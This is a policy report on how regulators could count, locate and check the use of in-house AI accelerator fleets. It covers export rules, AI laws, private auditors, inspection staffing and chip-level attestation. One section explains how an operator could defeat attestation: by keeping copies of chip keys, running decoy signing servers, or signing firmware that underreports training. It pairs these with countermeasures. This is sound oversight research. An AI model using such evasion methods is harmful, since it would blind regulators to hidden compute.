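The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If Google installs a TPU in Iowa and leaves it there, none of these happens. Shipping the same TPU to Google's own data center in Singapore is an export, even though the owner has not changed. Export law can therefore cover the foreign part of an in-house fleet but not the domestic part.

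For foreign sites, the bureau has already written rules that resemble a fleet audit. Under a program published in the Federal Register (2024), a data center abroad could apply for a standing authorization to receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to report twice a year on its inventory of those chips, when they arrived, who received them, what they were used to compute, and who its customers were. It also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials and could not move the chips to a site outside the authorization. The host government also had to give assurances.

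These reports cover number, location and use, so regulators could model a declaration on them. But the bureau could impose such terms only because applicants wanted chips they could not easily get otherwise, and it expected about ten applications. An American company installing its own chips at home would not need to apply, so the bureau could not impose the terms on it through this program.

The program's current terms are uncertain. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, created "universal" and "national" versions of the authorization, according to the notice *New BIS License Types C76*. The government never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded it.

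The rescission is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to import. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export rules.

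A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the site will supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Ironwood scores about 36,900, so 326 of them exceed the threshold.

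Two details of the BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access would be worth copying in a fleet audit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule's threshold applies to the combined total for "linked data centers", which removes the advantage of splitting a cluster among several buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive may need a license then.

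The rule still does not produce an inventory of any operator's fleet. It requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, and it exempts commercial recommendation systems, so enforcing it will sometimes depend on telling exempt workloads from others. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports. Those reports could give the bureau a partial record of TPUs and Trainium chips in the five countries, but they would not cover chips in Ohio or Iowa.

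### AI safety laws

The newer AI laws apply to domestic companies, but they regulate models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to list their accelerators. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, but an auditor checking whether a developer follows its safety framework has little reason to count chips or visit a data center.

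These duties also fall on the model's developer. When Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's Trainium chips, the laws cover Anthropic's safety practices, but owning the chips does not require Amazon to declare them. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it would probably not protect a technician who reported that a data hall was missing from a confidential inventory, because the omission would not violate the act.

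The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a compute audit. Providers that sell general-purpose models in the EU must document how much computation they used in training, even if they trained the models elsewhere, and give the documentation to the European Commission on request. For example, a declared run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would account for about 45 million Ironwood chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. But the Commission could not work out how many chip-hours remained unexplained without knowing the size of the whole fleet. The EU's energy reports for data centers do not supply that figure either.

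The frontier AI bills before Congress in late 2026 also focus on evaluating models, judging by Transformer's summary, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be well placed to request hardware records if the final text allowed it. The Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips, but its aim is to prevent smuggling, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

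| Rule | Number of chips | Location | Use | In-house chips in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | computing power of each large cluster | yes | large training runs | covered until January 2025 |
| Data-center authorization (2024) | full inventory | approved sites | uses and customers | not covered |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | some shipments abroad | five countries | customers tied to embargoed countries | not covered |
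| State AI laws | no | no | safety practices and incidents | developers covered, chips not counted |
| EU AI Act | no | no | computation used to train each model | models sold in the EU covered, chips not counted |

A new federal statute could require each operator to declare its accelerators and require suppliers under US jurisdiction to confirm the deliveries. It would also need to give auditors a right to enter the operators' sites. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to admit them, but can get one by showing they chose the site under a neutral plan. Drawing sites at random from the operator's inventory should be easy to defend as neutral.

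### Accredited private auditors

A regulator can leave some of the inspections to private firms. Aarne and Grunewald propose that importers of certain controlled goods, including AI chips, hire such firms to check that nobody has diverted the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security would accredit the firms, approve each audit plan, and penalize any firm that failed to carry out its plan. The firms would report suspected violations to the bureau.

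The candidates include large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, chip manufacturers, and start-ups. They would compete on price and could replace some site visits with cheaper methods if the bureau agreed. Grunewald and Aarne estimate, with high uncertainty, that three officials could set up the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it.

Their main argument is that enforcement would grow with the market. The bureau's enforcement budget has been flat in real terms and its computer systems are outdated, but each additional exported chip would bring in an audit fee, which they put at about 0.005% of the purchase price.

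The Bureau of Industry and Security already relies on outside verifiers in a narrower case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026, makes third-party testing a condition of licenses to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Testing a chip's performance in a laboratory is much simpler than auditing where thousands of chips are, so the policy is more a legal precedent than evidence that private audits work.

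Moving the scheme from exported chips to in-house fleets raises several problems.

Aarne and Grunewald would make audits a condition of an export license or of an exemption from one. An operator that keeps its chips in the United States needs neither, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring audits.

**An auditor checks only the goods it is hired to check.** For an export, the shipping documents define those goods. An operator that hired its own auditor could leave undeclared chips out of the contract, so the regulator would have to define the scope from suppliers' records and include every chip made to the operator's design.

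**The client pays the auditor**, so a firm that reports problems may lose the next contract. The alleged Super Micro scheme reportedly involved a "friendly" auditor. Accreditation and penalties would deter a firm from skipping visits, but it could still complete every step of an approved plan without closely examining what it found. The pressure would be worse with in-house fleets. An export auditor might have hundreds of clients, while a fleet auditor would have at most four large ones, and losing any of them could ruin the business.

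The regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor itself, paying it from a common fund that the operators finance, and changing firms every few years. It could also have its own staff repeat some visits. If they repeated one visit in ten, chosen at random after the auditor had reported, a firm that did 20 careless visits would face an 88% chance that at least one of them would be checked.

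**The designer of an in-house chip cannot be its auditor.** Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia says it will continue to verify chips at customers' sites after shipment. Nvidia may not want to lose a good customer, but it is at least a different company from the one it checks. Google designs its own TPUs, so an audit by the designer would be self-certification.

With these changes, private auditors seem a reasonable choice to do the counting. Officials would be better suited to question employees about secret training runs and search undeclared buildings, because those tasks may need subpoenas or warrants.

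### Routine visits and challenge inspections

Treaties generally distinguish routine inspections of declared sites from challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects a violation elsewhere. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection can cover any site in a member state, declared or not. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, explain that governments tend not to formally accuse a suspected violator that is protected by a great power. They therefore propose automatic triggers for an AI treaty. A new international organization would monitor electricity data, chip exports and cloud use, and a large enough anomaly would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another.

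The institutional part of the proposal is based on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the two parties 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. This supports a standing inspectorate for a treaty with many members. The treaty data provide no evidence about automatic triggers, and the proposal does not specify how to calibrate them.

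The inspection trigger would be difficult to calibrate. Suppose an operator has a million accelerators at 25 sites, each with 20 halls of 2,000, and an inspection follows whenever a hall's average power for the month is more than 10% above what its declared chips should draw. If faulty meters or late paperwork pushed 1% of readings from honest halls over that limit, the trigger would produce about 60 false alarms a year. An operator that knew the limit could also add nearly 200 undeclared chips to every hall, almost 100,000 in all, without setting off an alarm. The inspectors would need a second trigger for the fleet's total power, with a much smaller tolerance.

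Triggering audits based on announced capacity instead of meter readings would be even worse. The 2026 estimates of Microsoft's fleet would have triggered an audit over a gap of 1.8 million chips, most of which was probably due to unfinished buildings.

A domestic regulator can act without an accusation from a foreign government, but it may be reluctant to confront a company important to the economy or national security. Automatic triggers would help here too, if the law required the regulator either to inspect or to publish its reason for not inspecting. A hidden data hall with no meter would not set off a trigger, so the regulator should also be able to open an inspection based on a whistleblower's evidence.

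### How many inspectors would it take?

A rough staffing estimate can use the same operator, which has a million accelerators at 25 sites. Inspectors check 3,000 chips in each round of visits, or about 120 per site, which takes a team of four about five days. Travel, preparation and the report take another five days. The estimate assumes that inspectors make two rounds a year and resolve 40 of the 60 false alarms by video or from documents. Each employee works 200 days a year after leave and training.

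| Task | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | 50 visits, 4 people, 10 days | 2,000 |
| Follow-up visits | 20 visits, 4 people, 5 days | 400 |
| Supplier and purchase records | 4 full-time analysts | 800 |
| Power and cooling data | 2 full-time engineers | 400 |
| Job logs, interviews and re-runs | 6 full-time specialists | 1,200 |
| Management, legal work and security | 1 person for every 4 above | 1,200 |
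| **Total** | | **6,000, or 30 people** |

The visits take up less than half of the work. Visiting every quarter would raise the total to about 43 people. Spreading the same chips over 50 sites would raise it only to about 36, because each visit would be shorter. The figure of six specialists is the least certain, since nobody has yet audited the workloads of a fleet this size.

At $300,000 per person, including overhead, and $3,000 per person for each trip, the audit would cost about $10 million a year. That is four times Grunewald's figure for a million exported chips, mainly because this estimate includes long visits and checks on how the chips are used. It is still less than 0.1% of what a million Ironwoods would cost.

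Auditing four operators of that size would take 120 people and about $40 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $450 million for all its work in fiscal 2027, so the audits would use about 9% of its budget if Congress granted the full request. The bureau would have to hire, because its current staff manage only about 1,500 checks a year on exports of every kind. It would also need better records than the Inspector General found. For comparison, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces its treaty with about 100 international officials, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

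Recruiting staff may be harder than securing funding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who learn to read a hyperscaler's job logs also become more attractive to hyperscalers as employees, so an audit body could lose the people it trains. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons makes such losses worse by limiting staff to seven years.

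Most of the staff for a fleet audit, though, would not have to be hired from that market. Accountants can reconcile invoices, electrical engineers can check meters, and technicians can read serial numbers. Only the six specialists need to understand large training runs in detail. Budgeting $1 million for each of them instead of $300,000 would add $4.2 million a year per operator, which the regulator could recover through fees. The regulator would probably also need to impose a waiting period before inspectors could work for a company they had audited.

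## What would chip-level attestation add when the operator designs the chip?

An inspector who relies on records, meters and visits observes the accelerator from the outside. With chip-level attestation, the inspector could remotely request signed evidence from the accelerator itself. Most proposals for such attestation assume that the company being audited did not design the chip.

### From secret key to signed report

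Attestation starts at the factory, where each chip receives a private key that ordinary software can't read. The designer records the matching public key beside the chip's serial number.

When the chip powers up, it first runs a short, permanently built-in program. This program checks that the designer has signed the next layer of software, computes a hash of that layer, and then starts it. Each layer does the same for the one after it. This process, called secure boot, is meant to ensure that the chip runs only approved system software (the firmware and operating system that control everything else it does).

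The inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a reply containing that number, the hashes from startup and any other information the inspector requested. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The operator can't replay an old reply, because it would contain the wrong random number.

A valid signature shows which chip replied and what software it was running. The accuracy of the rest of the reply depends on that software.

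Baker and colleagues explain how the same features could provide evidence of how the chips are used. The operator labels each job as training or inference and states where the model and data will be in memory. The system software checks these labels against what the code does, then signs a certificate linking the result to the code and data that produced it. The chip keeps a protected count of its certificates so that the operator can't secretly delete one. Open-source software can already produce a limited version of these certificates. The hardest unsolved problem is recognizing a model or dataset that the operator has disguised.

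### What in-house accelerators already have

Among the hyperscalers, Google has announced the most hardware security for its accelerators. Baker and colleagues list Google, Nvidia, Huawei and Graphcore among the designers that have built or announced some version of confidential computing, which lets a program work on data while hiding it from the machine's owner. In Google's TPU 8tx, AMD host processors also check the identity of each accelerator, so at least the newest TPUs have an identity that another machine can verify.

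Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are not on that list. Amazon's cloud servers, including those with Trainium chips, have a separate security chip that checks the server's firmware at startup, but this check doesn't necessarily identify the accelerators inside the server. Microsoft and Google helped start Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its keys and controls secure boot, but that alone is not evidence that Microsoft's Maia chip uses it. Meta runs its own services on MTIA, so it has had less reason to advertise security features to customers.

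### Locating a chip by signal delay

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing a chip's signed replies to known servers as the most promising way to locate it, because this is much harder to falsify than GPS, though less precise. A transmitter beside the chip could imitate GPS satellites. Timing is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light, and delaying a reply only makes the chip seem farther away.

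The method is imprecise because signals in optical fiber travel only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If the inspector can't tell whether 0.32 milliseconds of a round trip came from distance or from these other delays, the chip's location is uncertain by 32 kilometers (20 miles). That is about the best accuracy the method can achieve, according to a figure that Voltgrid News attributes, via Tech Times, to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

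A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,260 square miles, enough to contain all the data centers around Ashburn, Virginia. The method could reveal that accelerators declared in Virginia were in Singapore, but not that the operator had moved them to an undeclared hall across town. This limitation matters more for a fleet audit than for export enforcement, because hyperscalers often have several sites close together.

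CSET's 2026 study, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compared five ways to locate exported chips: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

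The cost comparison may not apply to in-house fleets, which need far fewer visits per chip. The staffing estimate for a fleet of a million accelerators was about $10 per chip a year, roughly half of it for visits. Even if attestation were free and replaced every visit, it would save about $5 a year on a chip that costs around $12,000.

### Nvidia's tool and why it stops at Nvidia's chips

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has shipped.

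According to TechSpot, the customer installs a program that sends data about the hardware, including its physical location, to Nvidia's cloud service. The program works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but Converge Digest reports that only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation. A customer with older H100s can therefore use the program to monitor them but not to get signed proof of their identity. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can inspect it. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement.

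Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't verify a TPU, because Nvidia didn't design the chip or issue its keys. Nvidia also has commercial power over neoclouds, which need its chips. No TPU vendor has similar power over Google, since Broadcom and TSMC are suppliers that want its orders. Google could write a similar tool, but the data would go from Google's chips to Google, with no second company checking it.

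The proposed Chip Security Act would close only part of this gap. Avellar and Grunewald report that it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Because it applies to exported chips, it would probably cover TPUs that Google ships to its own data centers abroad, but not those it keeps in Iowa. The bill also doesn't prescribe a technology, and CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports it, says companies could choose periodic on-site audits.

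### Why require it?

Attestation would be especially useful between visits. In the earlier example, an operator moved accelerators between two halls so that 15,000 could pass for 20,000. If an inspector required replies from all 20,000 declared chips within the same minute, 5,000 replies would be missing. Inspectors could repeat the test every day. With one-kilobyte replies, a million accelerators would produce only a gigabyte of data per round.

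A secret key is also much harder to copy than a label. Attestation could cover halls that the operator considers too sensitive to inspect, because nobody would have to enter the building.

AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even imperfect location data could help a small agency decide where to send its inspectors. A wrong answer to a location check would be a reason to visit, and the inspectors could then rely on what they found instead of on the location data.

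Chip-level attestation could add the most in verifying how chips are used. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, because every other technical method infers a chip's activity from outside. Power readings leave some capacity unexplained, and a trustworthy count of operations inside the chip could reduce that amount to almost nothing. Attestation would also help at sites where training is legal, because a signed certificate could identify the particular run.

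Some of the components needed for chip-level attestation already exist. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that H100s already count operations, memory accesses and data transfers. But these counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator determined to cheat.

### Why not wait for it?

Inspectors could start checking serial numbers within a month if they had legal access, and could include every accelerator already installed. Attestation might require replacing some of those chips. Avellar and Grunewald think manufacturers could add secure location checks through a firmware update, but Scher and Thiergart think new chips may be necessary. They say H100s seem to have some protection against someone reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware, but that it is probably too weak.

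Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Replacing a million Ironwood TPUs would cost more than a thousand times as much as auditing them for a year.

New chips might not be secure either. Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand determined attacks. Most of their evidence comes from other high-performance chips and security hardware:

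- In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level certification.
- Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX have all had failures in secure boot.
- Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing a chip's identity.

People routinely bypassed secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. AI chip designers may also improve their security, though Baker and colleagues doubt that they have enough incentive, because better security can slow a chip down or delay its release. Also, a flaw in a chip's permanent startup program cannot be repaired after manufacture.

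Attestation would not eliminate inspection visits. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors open randomly chosen chips to look for tampering, unless secure boot is tamper-proof. Inspectors would also have to investigate chips that don't reply. If 1% of a million accelerators were switched off or under repair, an honest operator would have 10,000 chips that didn't reply, and inspectors would need other evidence to determine that the operator hadn't moved them.

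These are good reasons to begin with supplier records and visits when counting and locating accelerators. They are less persuasive for checking how the accelerators are used, where the alternatives to attestation are also unfinished and leave larger errors.

### The operator's own word

A neocloud would have to defeat Nvidia's security to fake an H100's signature, but Google could fake a TPU's signature without defeating anyone's, because it designs the chip, orders its manufacture and controls its keys and software.

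Suppose Google kept copies of the private keys of 5,000 TPUs and moved those chips to a secret site. It could then load the keys onto a few ordinary servers in the declared hall. These servers would answer every challenge with a valid signature, and the signal delay would match the declared location because the servers would be there. The inspector would wrongly conclude that all 5,000 TPUs were still in the hall.

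Google could also leave the keys alone and sign a version of the firmware that underreports training. If the inspector took the list of approved hashes from Google, that version would pass. A hidden command in the hardware could have the same effect. More simply, an operator could discover a security flaw and never fix it. Honest companies often ship flawed chips, so the inspector would struggle to prove intent.

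Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer might also misstate a chip's performance. If 100,000 accelerators were 25% faster than declared, their extra capacity would equal 18 million chip-hours a month at the declared speed, which on Ironwoods is enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outside customers can measure the speed of TPUs, but Maia and MTIA have few or no outside users to do the same.

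Much of Baker and colleagues' discussion of this concerns rival states, where the manufacturer may be as untrustworthy as the designer. A hyperscaler is less able to tamper with its chips secretly because TSMC makes them. According to a hardware expert they interviewed, many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, and the change would need several approvals. That makes a secret change after an outside review risky. These checks don't protect against a weakness that was in the approved design from the start, or against misuse of keys and firmware, which requires no change to the chip.

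Google also has customers who pay for confidential computing because they don't want to trust the owner of the machine. Google might lose business if they discovered that it could forge a TPU's signature. This commercial pressure is some reassurance about TPUs that Google rents out, but not about accelerators that a company uses only for its own work.

### Making the signature independent

The cheapest improvement would be to change who controls the keys. Each new chip could generate its own private key during its final factory test, while a third party recorded the public key and serial number. The operator would never receive a copy of the private key, provided the circuit doesn't leak it. From the recorded keys, the inspector would also know how many chips had been produced and should respond to attestation requests, and could ask about any the operator had left out of its declaration.

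This would need independent staff or equipment at packaging plants, many of them abroad, and would not help with chips already in use.

Firmware needs a separate safeguard. Designers normally have sole authority to sign updates, but Baker and colleagues suggest revoking that authority if the designer isn't trusted. A rule could require two signatures on each update, one from the operator and one from an independent reviewer. The reviewer would have to work quickly, because a delay in approving an urgent security fix would leave the whole fleet exposed. It would also have to protect its signing key, and its ability to withhold approval could give it considerable power over the operator. Dividing the reviewer's authority among several organizations would reduce that power but slow updates further.

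An outside design review would address hidden commands and weak circuits. Baker and colleagues propose that reviewers check that the design has no back doors and that the finished chips match it. To check the match, a laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but the laboratory could save time by examining only the part that handles security. It would still have to confirm that this part controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

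Scanning destroys the chips, but the expense is minor. If 300 randomly chosen Ironwoods all matched the design, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet had been altered, and the destroyed chips would cost $3.6 million. Disclosing a design that it has spent years developing would hurt the operator more. Reviewers can also miss subtle flaws.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more ambitious remedy, a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit with the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. Another company could make it from an open design such as Caliptra, so the inspector would not have to trust the operator's security circuits. But the processor would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the accelerator. Scher and Thiergart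 think a strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, because it could enforce the rules wherever the chip was.

Google's use of AMD host processors in the TPU 8tx is a small step toward attestation that is independent of the operator. AMD issues the keys for its own processors, so an inspector could check the host's signature without relying on Google. But the host still gets each TPU's identity from a chip that Google designed.

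*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes replacing keys, which someone might extract from a GPU, with fingerprints based on a chip's physical characteristics. The idea also suits in-house chips, because a designer can't easily choose the tiny differences between one finished chip and the next. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but a hyperscaler's fleet would be a much harder test. If one chip in 10,000 happened to match a given fingerprint, a fleet of 4 million would contain about 400 matches. The inspector would also need to take the first fingerprints independently and prevent the operator's software from replaying them.

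Ansari cites an estimate that metering inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to deploy widely. In-house fleets could adopt new features faster than the merchant market because one company decides what goes into every chip. If output grew as fast as Trainium2 shipments did in 2025, chips made in the last two years would make up 72% of all those ever made. The older 28% would still need inspections.

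Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals. That goal is realistic for auditing a company, because the company would have to explain a broken seal to its regulator. It would also let designers deploy useful features before solving the harder problem of making a chip tamper-proof.

### What each kind of evidence covers

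The last row of the table assumes that an independent party controls the keys and has checked the design and firmware. Otherwise, its entries are further claims by the operator.

| Evidence | Number | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory records | chips made, by serial number | none after shipment | none |
| Purchase records and accounts | chips received and retired | delivery addresses | customers' rentals |
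| Electricity data | rough estimate of running chips | halls drawing more power than declared | idle time and signs of training |
| Site visits | sample checks of the inventory | exact position on the day | limited, mainly network layout |
| Searches and informants | possible leads to undeclared chips | possible leads to undeclared sites | possible leads to secret training |
| Job logs, sensors and re-runs | none | none | checks on declared work, with some left unexplained |
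| Added by attestation alone | simultaneous replies from every listed chip that is running | each replying chip's approximate location without a visit | signed records from the chips that did the work |
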